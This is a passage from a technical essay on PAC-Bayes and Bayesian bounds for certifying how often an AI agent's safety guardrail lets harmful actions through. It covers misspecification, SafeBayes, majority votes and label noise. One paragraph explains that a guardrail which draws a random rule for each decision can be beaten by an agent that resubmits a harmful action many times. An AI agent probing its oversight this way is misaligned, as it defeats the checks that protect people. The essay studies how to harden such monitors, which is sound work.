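The average of this quantity over data sets is the sum over k of its value times the probability of k errors. The factors with p cancel, so the average is the same for a good rule and a bad one. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the average is at most 2√n. For 10,000 examples, the average is about 126 and 2√n is 200. He also extends the result to losses between 0 and 1 by showing that losses of exactly 0 or 1 are the worst case.

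The Bayesian proof depended on a similar cancellation, which worked only if a theory in the class was true. Here the cancellation works however poor the rule is, because both factors contain the rule's actual error rate.

**Markov's inequality.** Since the average over data sets is at most 2√n for each rule, it is also at most 2√n for a rule drawn from the prior. This step requires a prior that does not depend on the data. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity far exceeds its average, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

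average over h drawn from P of exp( n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)) ) ≤ 2√n/δ.

In the running example the right-hand side is 200/0.05, or 4,000.

**Change of measure.** The developer needs a statement about the posterior, and the last inequality concerns the prior. A formula due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan connects them. For any function f of the rules and any Q,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of exp(f) under P ).

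To prove it, define a third set of weights R, proportional to P(h)·exp(f(h)). Writing out the definitions shows that the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly KL(Q‖R), and a KL divergence is never negative. With n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)) as f, the formula gives

average under Q of n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

When the posterior puts all its weight on a single rule, arithmetic gives the same result. If 1,000 positive numbers have an average of at most 4,000, none can exceed 4,000,000. The exponential for the chosen rule is therefore at most 4,000,000, and its logarithm is at most ln 1,000 + ln 4,000, or about 15.2.

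The function kl is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the averages L̂(Q) and L(Q) is at most its average value. Dividing by n completes the proof.

Only the second step can fail, and it doesn't involve Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once. The developer may therefore inspect the data, try many posteriors and stop searching at any point.

### A certificate for one rule out of 1,000

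Suppose the developer chooses a rule that errs on 100 of the 10,000 labelled actions, an empirical risk of 1%. With a uniform prior, the bound is

kl(0.01, L(h)) ≤ (6.91 + 8.29)/10,000 = 0.00152.

The largest risk that satisfies this inequality is about 1.65%, so with 95% confidence, the rule errs on at most that share of fresh actions from the same distribution. A numerical bound computed from data is called a certificate. With Seeger's larger logarithmic term, the bound would have been 1.75%. Uniform convergence gave 3.3%, including a margin of 2.3 points.

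The improvement over uniform convergence comes from kl, which accounts for the fact that low error rates vary less by chance than moderate ones. If the rule had made no errors, the certificate would be 0.15%. At an empirical risk of 30%, the margin would be 2.6 points. The margin is of order 1/n when the rule makes no errors and 1/√n otherwise, and the developer does not need to know in advance which case applies.

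The certificate also shows when a class is bad. In the earlier example with a true harm rate of 20%, the guardrail accepts every action because the Bayesian bound never exceeds 5%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 labelled actions are harmful, its PAC-Bayes certificate is 21.7%, which is too high for deployment.

Spreading the posterior over several rules can reduce the divergence. If 100 of the 1,000 rules have an empirical risk of 1%, a posterior that weights those 100 equally has a divergence of ln 10, and the certificate falls to 1.53%. Continuous classes require spreading. For example, if the rules are thresholds between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior, a posterior on a single threshold has infinite divergence. Spreading the posterior uniformly over an interval of width 0.01 reduces the divergence to ln 100. If the average empirical risk of the thresholds in that interval is 1%, the certificate is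 about 1.59%.

Neural networks need the same treatment, because a network has many weights and each adds to the divergence. Alquier gives the formula for bell-shaped distributions. If the prior for a weight has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation s, that weight contributes

m²/2σ² + ½( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

A weight that the developer must specify to within a tenth of its prior spread adds at least 1.8 nats to the KL divergence in the bound, while one that works about as well anywhere in half the prior spread adds as little as 0.3. A million weights of the second kind would still contribute over 300,000 nats, far too many for a non-vacuous bound with 10,000 labels. Researchers have nevertheless computed non-vacuous bounds for networks as large as language models, using better priors and far more data.

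### The McAllester and Catoni forms

McAllester's 2003 bound is easier to read, since it states the margin directly:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

A slightly tighter version of the square-root bound follows from the Seeger–Maurer bound, because kl(q, p) is always at least 2(q − p)². The two sides are nearly equal when q is close to one half but far apart when q is small, so the square-root form is much looser than the Seeger–Maurer bound for a good rule.

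Olivier Catoni's bound, which Alquier sets out, has no term in ln n. Instead it contains a positive number λ that the developer fixes before seeing the data:

L(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −(λL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

With the ideal λ, this equals the Seeger–Maurer bound without its ln(2√n) term, so it is always a little tighter. But the ideal λ depends on the empirical risk and the divergence, and the developer doesn't know either yet. The table compares the bounds for 10,000 labels and 95% confidence. Its last column assumes a much larger class, in which the posterior has a divergence of 1,000 nats.

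| Bound | One rule of 1,000, empirical risk 1% | One rule of 1,000, empirical risk 30% | Divergence of 1,000 nats, empirical risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester (2003) | 4.2% | 33.2% | 23.5% |
| Seeger–Maurer | 1.65% | 32.6% | 12.9% |
| Catoni, λ fixed at 4,170 | 1.51% | 34.7% | 29.1% |
| Catoni, ideal λ for each column | 1.51% | 32.1% | 12.8% |

A λ of 4,170 is ideal for the first column but poor for the other two, where Catoni's bound is the loosest. A developer who is unsure which λ to use can prepare a list of values and use whichever gives the tightest bound, but this adds the logarithm of the list's length to the divergence. Ten values would raise the 1.51% to about 1.57%, if one of them is close to 4,170. Maurer points out that bounds without the ln n term multiply the divergence by a constant greater than one, so they are looser than his when the divergence grows faster than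 ln n, which he considers the usual case in machine learning.

### From certificates to oracle inequalities

The PAC-Bayes bounds above are empirical bounds, meaning that the developer can compute every quantity on their right-hand sides. They give an absolute guarantee about average loss but, as Alquier explains, they don't show whether the certified number could be improved. A developer with a certificate of 12% can't tell from it whether more data would help or whether no rule in the class does better.

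Oracle inequalities compare the learner with the best choice available to someone who knows the true risks, so they are relative guarantees. Because they contain unknown risks, nobody can compute a certificate from them. The literature uses "PAC-Bayes bounds" for both oracle inequalities and bounds that can be computed from data, so it is easy to mistake a guarantee of near-optimal performance for a guarantee of good performance.

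An oracle inequality can be derived from an empirical bound. The derivation starts from a simpler bound of Catoni's, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/8n + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ.

For a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the right-hand side is the Gibbs posterior,

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·exp(−λL̂(h)) / Z,

where Z makes the weights add up to 1. This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = −λL̂(h), because the gap in that formula is zero only when Q is proportional to P(h)·exp(f(h)). If λ is 921, a rule with one percentage point more training error than another gets about 1/10,000 of the other's weight, assuming equal priors. A larger λ concentrates the posterior on the rules with the fewest errors, and a λ of zero returns the prior. As Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*,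 note, the Gibbs posterior becomes an ordinary Bayesian posterior when exp(−λL̂(h)) is the likelihood of the data under a model.

Since the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound, its risk is no larger than the right-hand side for any other Q. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that L̂(Q) exceeds L(Q) by at most the same margin. Allowing each statement a failure probability of δ/2 and substituting the second into the first gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q,

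L(Q_λ) ≤ L(Q) + λ/4n + 2( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ) )/λ.

The empirical risk has disappeared. Now let Q put all its weight on the best rule in the class. With a uniform prior over 1,000 rules, L(Q) becomes L*, the divergence becomes ln 1,000, and a λ of 921 gives

L(Q_λ) ≤ L* + 0.046.

The union bound gave the same margin, 4.6 points, for the rule with the fewest training errors. If the bound has to hold on average over data sets, instead of for 95% of them, the margin is 1.9 points.

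Faster rates need an extra assumption about the data, such as the Bernstein condition. This condition requires a constant K such that, for every rule, the mean squared difference between its loss and the best rule's loss is at most K times the difference between their risks. Rules that are nearly as good as the best one must then agree with it on nearly all actions. Under this condition the average margin shrinks as 1/n, and for K = 1 in the running example it would be 0.28 points. Realizability implies the condition with K = 1. The condition can also hold with noisy labels, if the class contains the best conceivable rule and no action is about equally likely to be harmful or harmless. This is weaker than assuming a perfect rule, but it still assumes a fit between the class and the truth, which the certificate of 1.65% does not.

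Gibbs posteriors over large classes are hard to compute, so Alquier and colleagues study approximations that restrict Q to a convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions. The empirical bound applies to the approximation, using the approximation's own empirical risk and its divergence from the prior. A poor approximation may therefore have a worse bound, but the bound is still valid. By contrast, the Bayesian bound on harm can be false if the approximate posterior misses a mode.

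### Random rules and majority votes

L(Q) averages over rules as well as actions, so it describes a guardrail that draws a new rule from the posterior for every action (Seeger calls this a Gibbs classifier). If the posterior puts all its weight on one rule, the 1.65% applies to that rule itself. A posterior spread over several rules can have a lower certificate, but then the bound covers only the randomised guardrail.

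A guardrail that draws a new rule at random for each decision is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose rules with 10% of the posterior weight would accept a certain harmful action. An agent that submits the action 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. Drawing one rule and keeping it avoids this, and Alquier gives a bound for that case. The bound replaces the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), where h is the rule drawn, and its 95% confidence covers the random choice of rule as well as the random sample of data.

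A more natural way to remove the randomness is to take a majority vote of the rules, weighted by the posterior. When the vote is wrong about an action, rules with at least half the weight are wrong about it, so a randomly drawn rule is wrong with probability at least one half. The vote's risk is therefore at most 2L(Q), and a certificate of 1.53% for the random guardrail becomes 3.06% for the vote. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) derives the same factor from Markov's inequality.

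In the worst case the factor is real. If rules with just over half the weight err on the same 2% of actions and no rule errs elsewhere, the random guardrail has a risk of about 1% and the vote a risk of 2%. But if every rule errs on a different 1% of actions, the vote is never wrong. The factor-two bound cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores how often the rules disagree. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) notes that it is tight only when the average risk is low, and uses a bound that includes disagreement, known as the C-bound:

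risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2L(Q))² / (1 − 2D),

where D is the probability that two rules drawn from Q disagree, and L(Q) is below one half. With an average risk of 30% and a disagreement of 40%, the C-bound gives 20%, while the factor of two gives 60%. The developer must also estimate D from data, which adds its own margin. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), most PAC-Bayesian analyses still bound the vote only through such substitutes and do not control its own risk directly.

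### What the average leaves out

A certificate of 1.65% allows about 165 errors in 10,000 fresh actions and, unlike the credible-set bound, gives no guarantee about any particular action. It applies only to the distribution from which the labeled examples were drawn. Its proof requires those examples to be independent, although other PAC-Bayes bounds allow some forms of dependence.

The bound also counts every error equally, because the loss is either 0 or 1. A developer might prefer a loss that measures how much harm each error does. The proof still works if that loss has a known maximum, but the margin in Catoni's simpler bound grows in proportion to the maximum. Without a maximum, the exponential moment in the first step of the proof may be infinite. Suppose one action in a million causes a disaster with a loss of a million, and every other action has a loss of zero. The expected loss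 is one per action, but a sample of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing no disaster, and then its average loss is zero.

No proof can recover information about rare, large losses from a sample that lacks them, so every bound for unbounded losses assumes something about them. Alquier shows that Catoni's simpler bound carries over almost unchanged if large losses are about as rare as they would be under a bell curve. Alquier and colleagues need a condition of this kind to hold only on average over the prior, so a prior that gives little weight to rules with extreme losses can satisfy it.

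A much weaker assumption is that the variance of the loss is at most some known number κ. One bound of this type in Alquier's tutorial replaces the KL divergence with the chi-square divergence, which grows much faster as the posterior concentrates:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( κ(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) / nδ ).

For one rule out of 1,000, the term 1 + χ² is 1,000 rather than its logarithm. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is then √(2κ), or about 1.4 times the largest standard deviation allowed. In the disaster example, the standard deviation is about 1,000 units, so the margin would be about 1,400 units, while the expected loss is one unit.

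Another option is to cap the loss, for example by recording every loss above 100 units as exactly 100. The certificate then covers the capped loss. Alquier's version adds the expected loss above the cap as a separate term, which the developer has to bound using knowledge from outside the sample.

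## Does ordinary Bayesian updating keep such guarantees when every hypothesis is false?

A PAC-Bayes certificate is valid for any posterior, including the one that Bayes' rule produces. But a valid bound on loss can still be high, so it matters whether Bayesian updating finds good hypotheses when all of them are false. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a hypothesis gave to what happened, Bayesian updating does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. Its share of wrong decisions, though, can stay well above that of the best hypothesis no matter how much data arrives.

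### The log-loss guarantee

Let w(h) be the prior weight of theory h, and let p_h(D) be the probability that h gives to a whole sequence of data D. The Bayesian mixture gives D the weighted average of these probabilities, m(D). This average is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(h)p_h(D), so m(D) ≥ w(h)p_h(D) and

−ln m(D) ≤ −ln p_h(D) + ln(1/w(h)).

The left-hand side is the total log loss of a learner that predicts each observation with the current weighted average of the theories' predictions, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations. The bound holds for every theory in the class and every sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, the learner's total loss over all 10,000 actions is at most 6.9 nats more than that of the best theory.

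This is a relative guarantee. In the earlier example, where the theories predict harm rates of 1% and 5% and the true rate is 20%, the 5% theory loses about 6,400 nats over 10,000 actions. The mixture loses at most 0.7 nats more than that theory, but a correct theory would have lost only about 5,000.

A low log loss also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the learner always predicts the label it considers more probable. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the actual label a probability of at most one half, which costs at least one bit, or 0.69 nats. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, combine this with the mixture bound. They turn each rule into a set of theories, which say that the rule's verdict is wrong with some fixed probability, the same for every input. If the best rule errs on a fraction μ of independent examples,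 the Bayesian learner's long-run share of mistakes is at most

H(μ) = μ log₂(1/μ) + (1 − μ) log₂(1/(1 − μ)).

This limit is 8% when the best rule errs on 1% of actions, and 40% when it errs on 8%. When the best rule errs on 20%, the limit is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

### The closest theory can be the worst about harm

With i.i.d. data, each observation changes the log ratio of two theories' weights by, on average, the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. In a finite class, nearly all the weight therefore ends up on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. Robert Berk gave general conditions for this in 1966. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for i.i.d. data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the closest ones.

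The posterior may converge more slowly when every theory is false than when one is true. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, considers a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and two theories that put the rate at 20% and 80%. The 80% theory is closer to the truth, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 10% chance that the posterior does not favour it. If the true rate were 80%, this would practically never happen.

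KL divergence depends on everything the theories predict, and harm may be a small part of that. Suppose the learner records whether each action finishes within a second, which is true half the time, and whether it causes harm, which happens 1% of the time, independently of speed. Theory A assigns the correct probability to harm but predicts that 70% of actions finish within a second, while Theory B is correct about speed but assigns harm a probability of 0.1%.

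| | Divergence due to speed | Divergence due to harm | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A (harm 1%) | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Theory B (harm 0.1%) | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Theory B is closer to the truth. After 1,000 actions it leads theory A by about 73 nats, so A has long been out of the credible set and the Bayesian bound on harm has fallen to 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. A guardrail that rejects actions with more than a 0.5% chance of harm would accept every action, even though the mixture's log loss is excellent throughout.

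Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, explain that a misspecified posterior concentrates on the closest model. The quantity of interest usually has a different value under that model than in reality, and more data will not remove this bias.

### When the posterior never finds the best rule

In an infinite class, the posterior may not even converge to the closest theory. Grünwald and Langford prove this with a construction in which the best rule errs on a random 20% of actions. There are infinitely many other rules, all of which are right on, say, 30% of actions. The other 70% are hard, and on these each inferior rule's verdict is an independent coin toss, so each inferior rule errs on 35% of all actions.

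After n actions, about 0.7n of them were hard. Any given inferior rule has a chance of 2 to the power −0.7n of having judged them all correctly, so one of the first 2^(0.7n) inferior rules has probably done so. The prior gives the kth rule a weight of roughly 1/k, so this lucky rule starts with a weight of about 2 to the power −0.7n, a penalty of 0.7 bits per action. It has made no mistakes, so its best-fitting theory loses almost nothing on the data. The best rule has no such penalty, but its mistakes add a loss of H(0.2), or 0.72 bits per action. The lucky rule is therefore ahead of the best rule by 0.02 bits per action, and its lead grows with the amount of data.

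On fresh actions, the lucky rule errs 35% of the time, like the others. It soon loses its lead, but by then another rule further down the list has done well by chance on all the data so far. As van Ommen puts it, the posterior stays on bad models forever, although the particular model keeps changing.

When the best rule has a risk of 20%, Grünwald and Langford can choose the inferior rules' error rate so that the risk of the single most probable rule stays arbitrarily close to 36%. For the full Bayesian learner, which averages over all the rules, a modified construction gives a risk of about 25.9%. They suspect that averaging does as badly as the single rule in the worst case, but they have no proof. A well-chosen prior does not help, since the result still holds when the best rule is drawn from the prior.

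The example also shows that the adaptation suggested by Bengio and colleagues needs a further condition. Their theorem allows countably infinite classes, but in the example's class the posterior does not converge to the closest theory, even though that theory is unique and may have a prior weight close to 1. Grünwald and Langford can make the KL divergence between the truth and the closest theory as small as they like, and the posterior still fails to converge. Showing that the class contains a theory very close to the truth is therefore not enough for a Bayesian guarantee.

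PAC-Bayes works with the same rules and the same prior. McAllester's simplest bound is about 49% for the lucky rule because its prior weight is so small, even though its training error is zero. The bound for the best rule approaches 20% as n grows. Grünwald and Langford prove that if δ is set to 1/n, choosing the rule with the lowest such bound attains the best-in-class risk in the limit, for every distribution and every prior that gives all the rules some weight.

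They agree that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. But they defend the way they turn rules into theories, because they asked three Bayesians how they would handle the problem and all three gave the same answer. The failure also requires a very large class of rules. If the class is finite or has a finite VC dimension, the posterior eventually finds the best rule. For a finite class of N rules, the analysis implies trouble only while there are fewer than about log₂ N examples. That is ten examples for the 1,000 rules, but 10,000 for a class of all 10,000-bit programs.

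If every mixture of its theories were added to the class, the posterior would converge, since consistency results exist for classes closed under mixing, but it can converge to a predictor worse than any of the original rules. Grünwald and Langford show this with three rules. On each example, one rule, chosen at random, is right, and a single coin toss decides whether the other two are both right or both wrong. Each rule therefore errs a third of the time. The mixture closest to the truth weights the three equally, which amounts to a majority vote. The two rules that share a coin toss always form the majority, so the vote errs half the time.

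### The same failure in ordinary regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the problem in a more familiar setting. They simulated data in which an outcome depends weakly on four of 50 input variables, plus random noise. The learner averages over linear models that use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 variables. These models all assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The main experiment makes this false by replacing about half the data points, chosen by coin toss, with points where every input and the outcome are zero. These points lie on the correct regression line, which is among those the learner considers, so the models are wrong only about the noise.

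Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian updating did very well when the noise assumption was true and very badly when it was false. In the latter case, it gave most of its weight to models with far too many variables and was overconfident about its accuracy. According to van Ommen, its squared error was about three times the best attainable until roughly 100 data points. It recovered with more data, but recovery took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many variables. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), which surveys a closely related method of choosing models by how well they compress the data, notes that even with finitely many submodels, the selected one may be arbitrarily bad at fairly large sample sizes.

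Van Ommen explains why the log loss was good throughout. The mixture predicted the easy points at zero with a very small variance, which greatly reduced its log loss. Its predictions elsewhere were wrong, but they raised the log loss by less than this reduction. The mixture can have a small variance at zero and a larger one elsewhere, which no single model in the class can do. It therefore achieved a lower log loss than the best single model while predicting the outcome badly.

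He calls this hypercompression, and it can serve as a warning. If some theory is true, the chance that the mixture ever beats it by K nats is at most e^(−K). This is Ville's inequality again, because when the mixture leads by K nats, the theory's weight has fallen to e^(−K) times its prior value. In one run, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best model after about 90 points.

A developer who does not know which model is best can use a related quantity, the mixability gap. This is the average log loss of a theory drawn from the posterior, minus the log loss of the mixture. Van Ommen proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the total gap to grow very slowly, so a large gap is evidence of misspecification. But the gap can also be small when every theory is false. In the example where the theories give rates of 1% and 5% and the true rate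 is 20%, the posterior settles on the 5% theory within a few dozen actions, and the gap nearly vanishes.

### Smaller learning rates and better losses

One repair is to give the data less weight. A generalised posterior multiplies each theory's prior weight by its likelihood raised to a power η, the learning rate, which is 1 in ordinary Bayesian updating. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, a learning rate of one half reduces the best rule's penalty for mistakes from 0.72 to 0.36 bits per action, while the lucky rule's handicap stays at 0.7 bits, so the posterior favours the best rule.

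The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth. Choosing it by Bayesian methods doesn't work, because they judge each rate by the log loss of the mixture, which is the quantity that hypercompression makes misleadingly good. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm changes the criterion:

1. List some candidate learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalised posterior from the earlier ones, and record the average log loss of a single theory drawn from it.
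3. Add up these losses and choose the rate with the smallest total.

A theory drawn at random from the posterior can't have a lower expected log loss than the best theory in the class, because its predictions aren't averaged with those of other theories. This expected loss is low only if the posterior puts most of its weight on theories that predict well individually.

In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard updating when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong. When half the points carried almost no information, it needed about twice as much data as in the correct case, as one would expect of a good method. Raising the number of variables to 100 hardly affected it. The supporting theorem, which Grünwald proved in 2012, requires that the probabilities any two theories assign to an observation never differ by more than a fixed factor. It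 also applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far, not to the latest posterior.

SafeBayes restores convergence to the theory closest to the truth in KL divergence. In the example with speed and harm, that is theory B, so a smaller learning rate would only delay the error. The developer has to change the loss as well. The Gibbs posterior allows this because it weights hypotheses by any loss the developer chooses. If the loss is the log loss on harm alone, speed no longer counts, and theory A gains 0.014 nats on B with each action. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of A over B after 10,000 labels are typically about a million to one.

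Syring and Martin prove that, under conditions on the loss and the prior, a Gibbs posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest risk for the chosen loss. Their proof typically requires a learning rate below a constant that depends on the unknown distribution. In practice, one can let the rate fall slowly as data accumulate, with little effect on the speed of convergence. The method can only choose among the hypotheses it is given, so if they all badly understate harm, the one it selects will too.

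### Where the Bayesian and PAC-Bayesian posteriors coincide

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, use the log loss in a PAC-Bayes bound. With this loss, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior if its parameter λ equals the number of examples n. SafeBayes searches for a smaller learning rate η, which means a smaller λ, since λ = ηn in general.

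For this loss, the Bayesian posterior minimises nL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), the trade-off between fit and complexity in Catoni's bound. The minimum is −ln m(D), where m(D) is the probability that the mixture gives to the data. Statisticians call m(D) the marginal likelihood and often use it to choose between classes of models. Other things being equal, a class with a higher marginal likelihood has a lower PAC-Bayes bound. This gives a justification for the practice that does not assume a true model.

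The bound holds only if the log loss lies between two known numbers a and b, so Germain and colleagues first exclude theories that give any outcome too small a probability. With λ = n, their counterpart of Catoni's simpler bound contains the term (b − a)²/2, which does not shrink as data accumulate. If every theory puts the probability of harm between 1% and 99%, this term is about 10.6 nats, and the bound is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 4.6 nats. A sharper inequality would reduce the constant, but some penalty has to remain at λ = n, because the lucky rules in Grünwald and Langford's construction still dominate the posterior when the prior confines every error rate to between 1% and 99%. That restriction adds only about 0.014 bits per action to their log loss.

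Setting λ to √n makes the margin vanish as n grows, but it slows learning. With 10,000 labels, the learning rate is 0.01 and the margin for one theory out of 1,000 is about 0.2 nats. That is still several times the average loss of 0.056 nats for a theory that is exactly right about a 1% rate of harm.

Another difficulty is that the KL term can be very large for models with many parameters. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) give a finite-sample bound on how much a Gibbs posterior's average risk exceeds that of the best parameter setting. The bound's complexity term depends on how much prior weight lies on settings nearly as good as the best.

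In a regular model with d parameters, the prior weight of settings whose excess risk is below ε shrinks like ε^(d/2), which leads to a complexity term of about (d/2) ln n. But in a neural network, many different settings compute the same function, so the parameters can change in some directions without affecting the risk. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the real log canonical threshold, which is roughly half the number of directions that do affect the risk. If a network has a million parameters but only 100 such directions near its best settings, then with 10,000 examples the complexity term divided by n falls from about 460 to about 0.05, ignoring constants.

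Wang and Yang apply the method to filling in missing entries of a matrix and to neural networks for regression and classification, and obtain much tighter bounds than those based on the size of the whole class. They assume i.i.d. data and limit how heavy the tails of the loss can be, but the class need not contain the truth. The threshold depends on the true risk of every parameter setting near the best one, so a developer has to derive it from a mathematical analysis of the model and cannot just measure it on the labelled actions. The resulting bound is relative to the risk of the best setting, which remains unknown.

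## What turns a relative guarantee into a bound on harmful actions?

Anyone approving a guardrail wants to know how often harmful actions will get through. A relative guarantee such as Wang and Yang's gives no numerical bound, and a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds only the guardrail's errors. A developer can bound how often harmful actions get through without assuming that any theory in the class is true, but this requires either trustworthy labels or a theory that is nearly right.

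### From errors to harmful actions

A harmful action gets through only if the guardrail accepts it, and accepting a harmful action is an error. So for any rule h,

probability that an action is harmful and h accepts it ≤ L(h).

The rule with a certificate of 1.65% therefore lets a harmful action through in at most 1.65% of proposals, with 95% confidence. This step doesn't depend on how the actions cause harm.

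Only the actions that the guardrail accepts affect people. Dividing the certified bound by the acceptance rate gives a bound on the share of those actions that are harmful. If the guardrail accepts half of all proposals, at most 3.3% of the accepted actions are harmful. If it accepts only 5%, the bound rises to 33%. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer uses the same ratio. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) calls the acceptance rate "coverage" and the error rate among accepted cases "selective risk". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm that keeps the selective risk below a chosen target with stated confidence.

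The developer has to measure the acceptance rate but can do so without labels. If the guardrail accepts half of 10,000 fresh actions, its true acceptance rate is at least 48.8% with 95% confidence. Using 48.8% instead of 50% raises the bound from 3.3% to 3.4%.

The bound is tighter if the loss is 1 only when the rule accepts a harmful action. Suppose 20 of the rule's 100 errors were harmful actions it accepted and the other 80 were harmless actions it rejected. With this loss, the empirical risk falls from 1% to 0.2% and the certificate from 1.65% to 0.56%. At most 1.1% of accepted actions are then harmful. The developer still has to check the acceptance rate, because a guardrail that rejects everything has a loss of zero.

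Even a low certificate can be worthless if harm is rare. When 1% of proposals are harmful, a guardrail that accepts everything errs on only 1% of them. A more useful measure is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail misses. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to control this share with conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vovk's variant calibrates each label separately, so the guarantee holds for harmful examples specifically. A guardrail that accepts an action only when the set excludes "harmful" can then be made to miss at most, say, 5% of harmful actions on average, which is 0.05% of all proposals if 1% are harmful.

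Error rates measured separately for each label also show how much the mix of actions matters. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models, which screen requests to a language model. One, WildGuard, correctly classified 91.7% of harmless requests and 89.1% of harmful ones. The table shows what these rates imply for different mixes of harmless and harmful requests.

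| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of accepted requests that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 35%, as in the test data | 6.0% |
| 50% | 10.7% |

The guard model is the same in every row, so a certificate computed on one mix doesn't apply to another. Correcting for a changed distribution is a separate problem, and it is especially serious when an agent's own actions cause the change.

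The labels also have to be right. A certificate bounds how often the guardrail disagrees with the recorded labels. If it is wrong about an action, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so

true risk ≤ risk measured against the labels + share of wrong labels.

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the 1.65% becomes 2.65%. Huang and colleagues took their labels from more than 55 public data sets and mapped the original annotations to "harmful" or "harmless". A language model then wrote explanations for the labels, another checked that the labels and explanations agreed, and people inspected samples. These checks are sensible, but an explanation can agree with a mistaken label, so they don't provide an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. That would require an independent audit of a random sample.

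The bound therefore assumes correct labels and an unchanged distribution instead of realizability. These are strong assumptions, but a developer can investigate both, whereas nobody can confirm by inspection that a class of theories contains the true one.

### Estimating the best-in-class risk

The same labels can turn a relative guarantee into an absolute one, because they bound L* from above and below. The best rule is at least as good as the rule the developer chose, so L* is also at most 1.65%.

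For the lower limit, suppose that no rule in the class made fewer errors than the chosen rule's 100. The distribution determines which rule is best, so that rule is fixed before anyone draws the data, even though nobody knows which one it is. The developer can therefore apply a single-rule bound to it, without a union bound, and the limit does not depend on the number of rules in the class. If L* were below 0.78%, the best rule would have had less than a 5% chance of making 100 or more errors on 10,000 actions. The best rule did make at least 100, because every rule did, so L* is at least 0.78%, with 95% confidence.

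Given the two limits on L*, more labels might reduce the 1.65% bound, but not below 0.78%, so a developer who needs 0.1% has to find a better class.

The certificate directly bounds the risk of a rule that already exists, so a bound on L* adds nothing there. It is useful for a rule that hasn't been trained yet. Suppose the developer plans to retrain the guardrail on 10,000 new labels from the same distribution. The relative guarantee for the rule with the fewest training errors has a margin of 4.6 points. Adding that to the 1.65% bound on L* shows that the new rule's risk will be at most about 6.3%. Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A developer could also bound L* without new labels if the class contained a comparator already known to be safe.

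### When some theory is nearly true

Labelled actions provide little information about kinds of harm that have not happened yet. A theory of how the world works may predict such harm, which is why Bengio's approach uses theories. A weaker condition than realizability is that some theory in the class is close to the truth.

Suppose that theory h has an average KL divergence of ε nats per observation from the true process. Over n observations, the total log loss of the Bayesian mixture exceeds that of h by at most ln(1/w(h)), where w(h) is the theory's prior weight. Now subtract the log loss of the true process from both, average over the data that this process might produce, and divide by n. The result is

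average divergence of the mixture's predictions from the truth ≤ ε + ln(1/w(h))/n.

For one of 1,000 equally weighted theories, the last term is 0.00069 nats after 10,000 observations and 0.000007 after a million. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives a similar theorem for environment models, which predict what an agent will observe given its actions. If the class contains a good model of the unknown environment, the mixture predicts well too. The bound applies to the mixture, not to any single theory, so it holds even in Grünwald and Langford's construction, where the posterior never concentrates on the closest theory.

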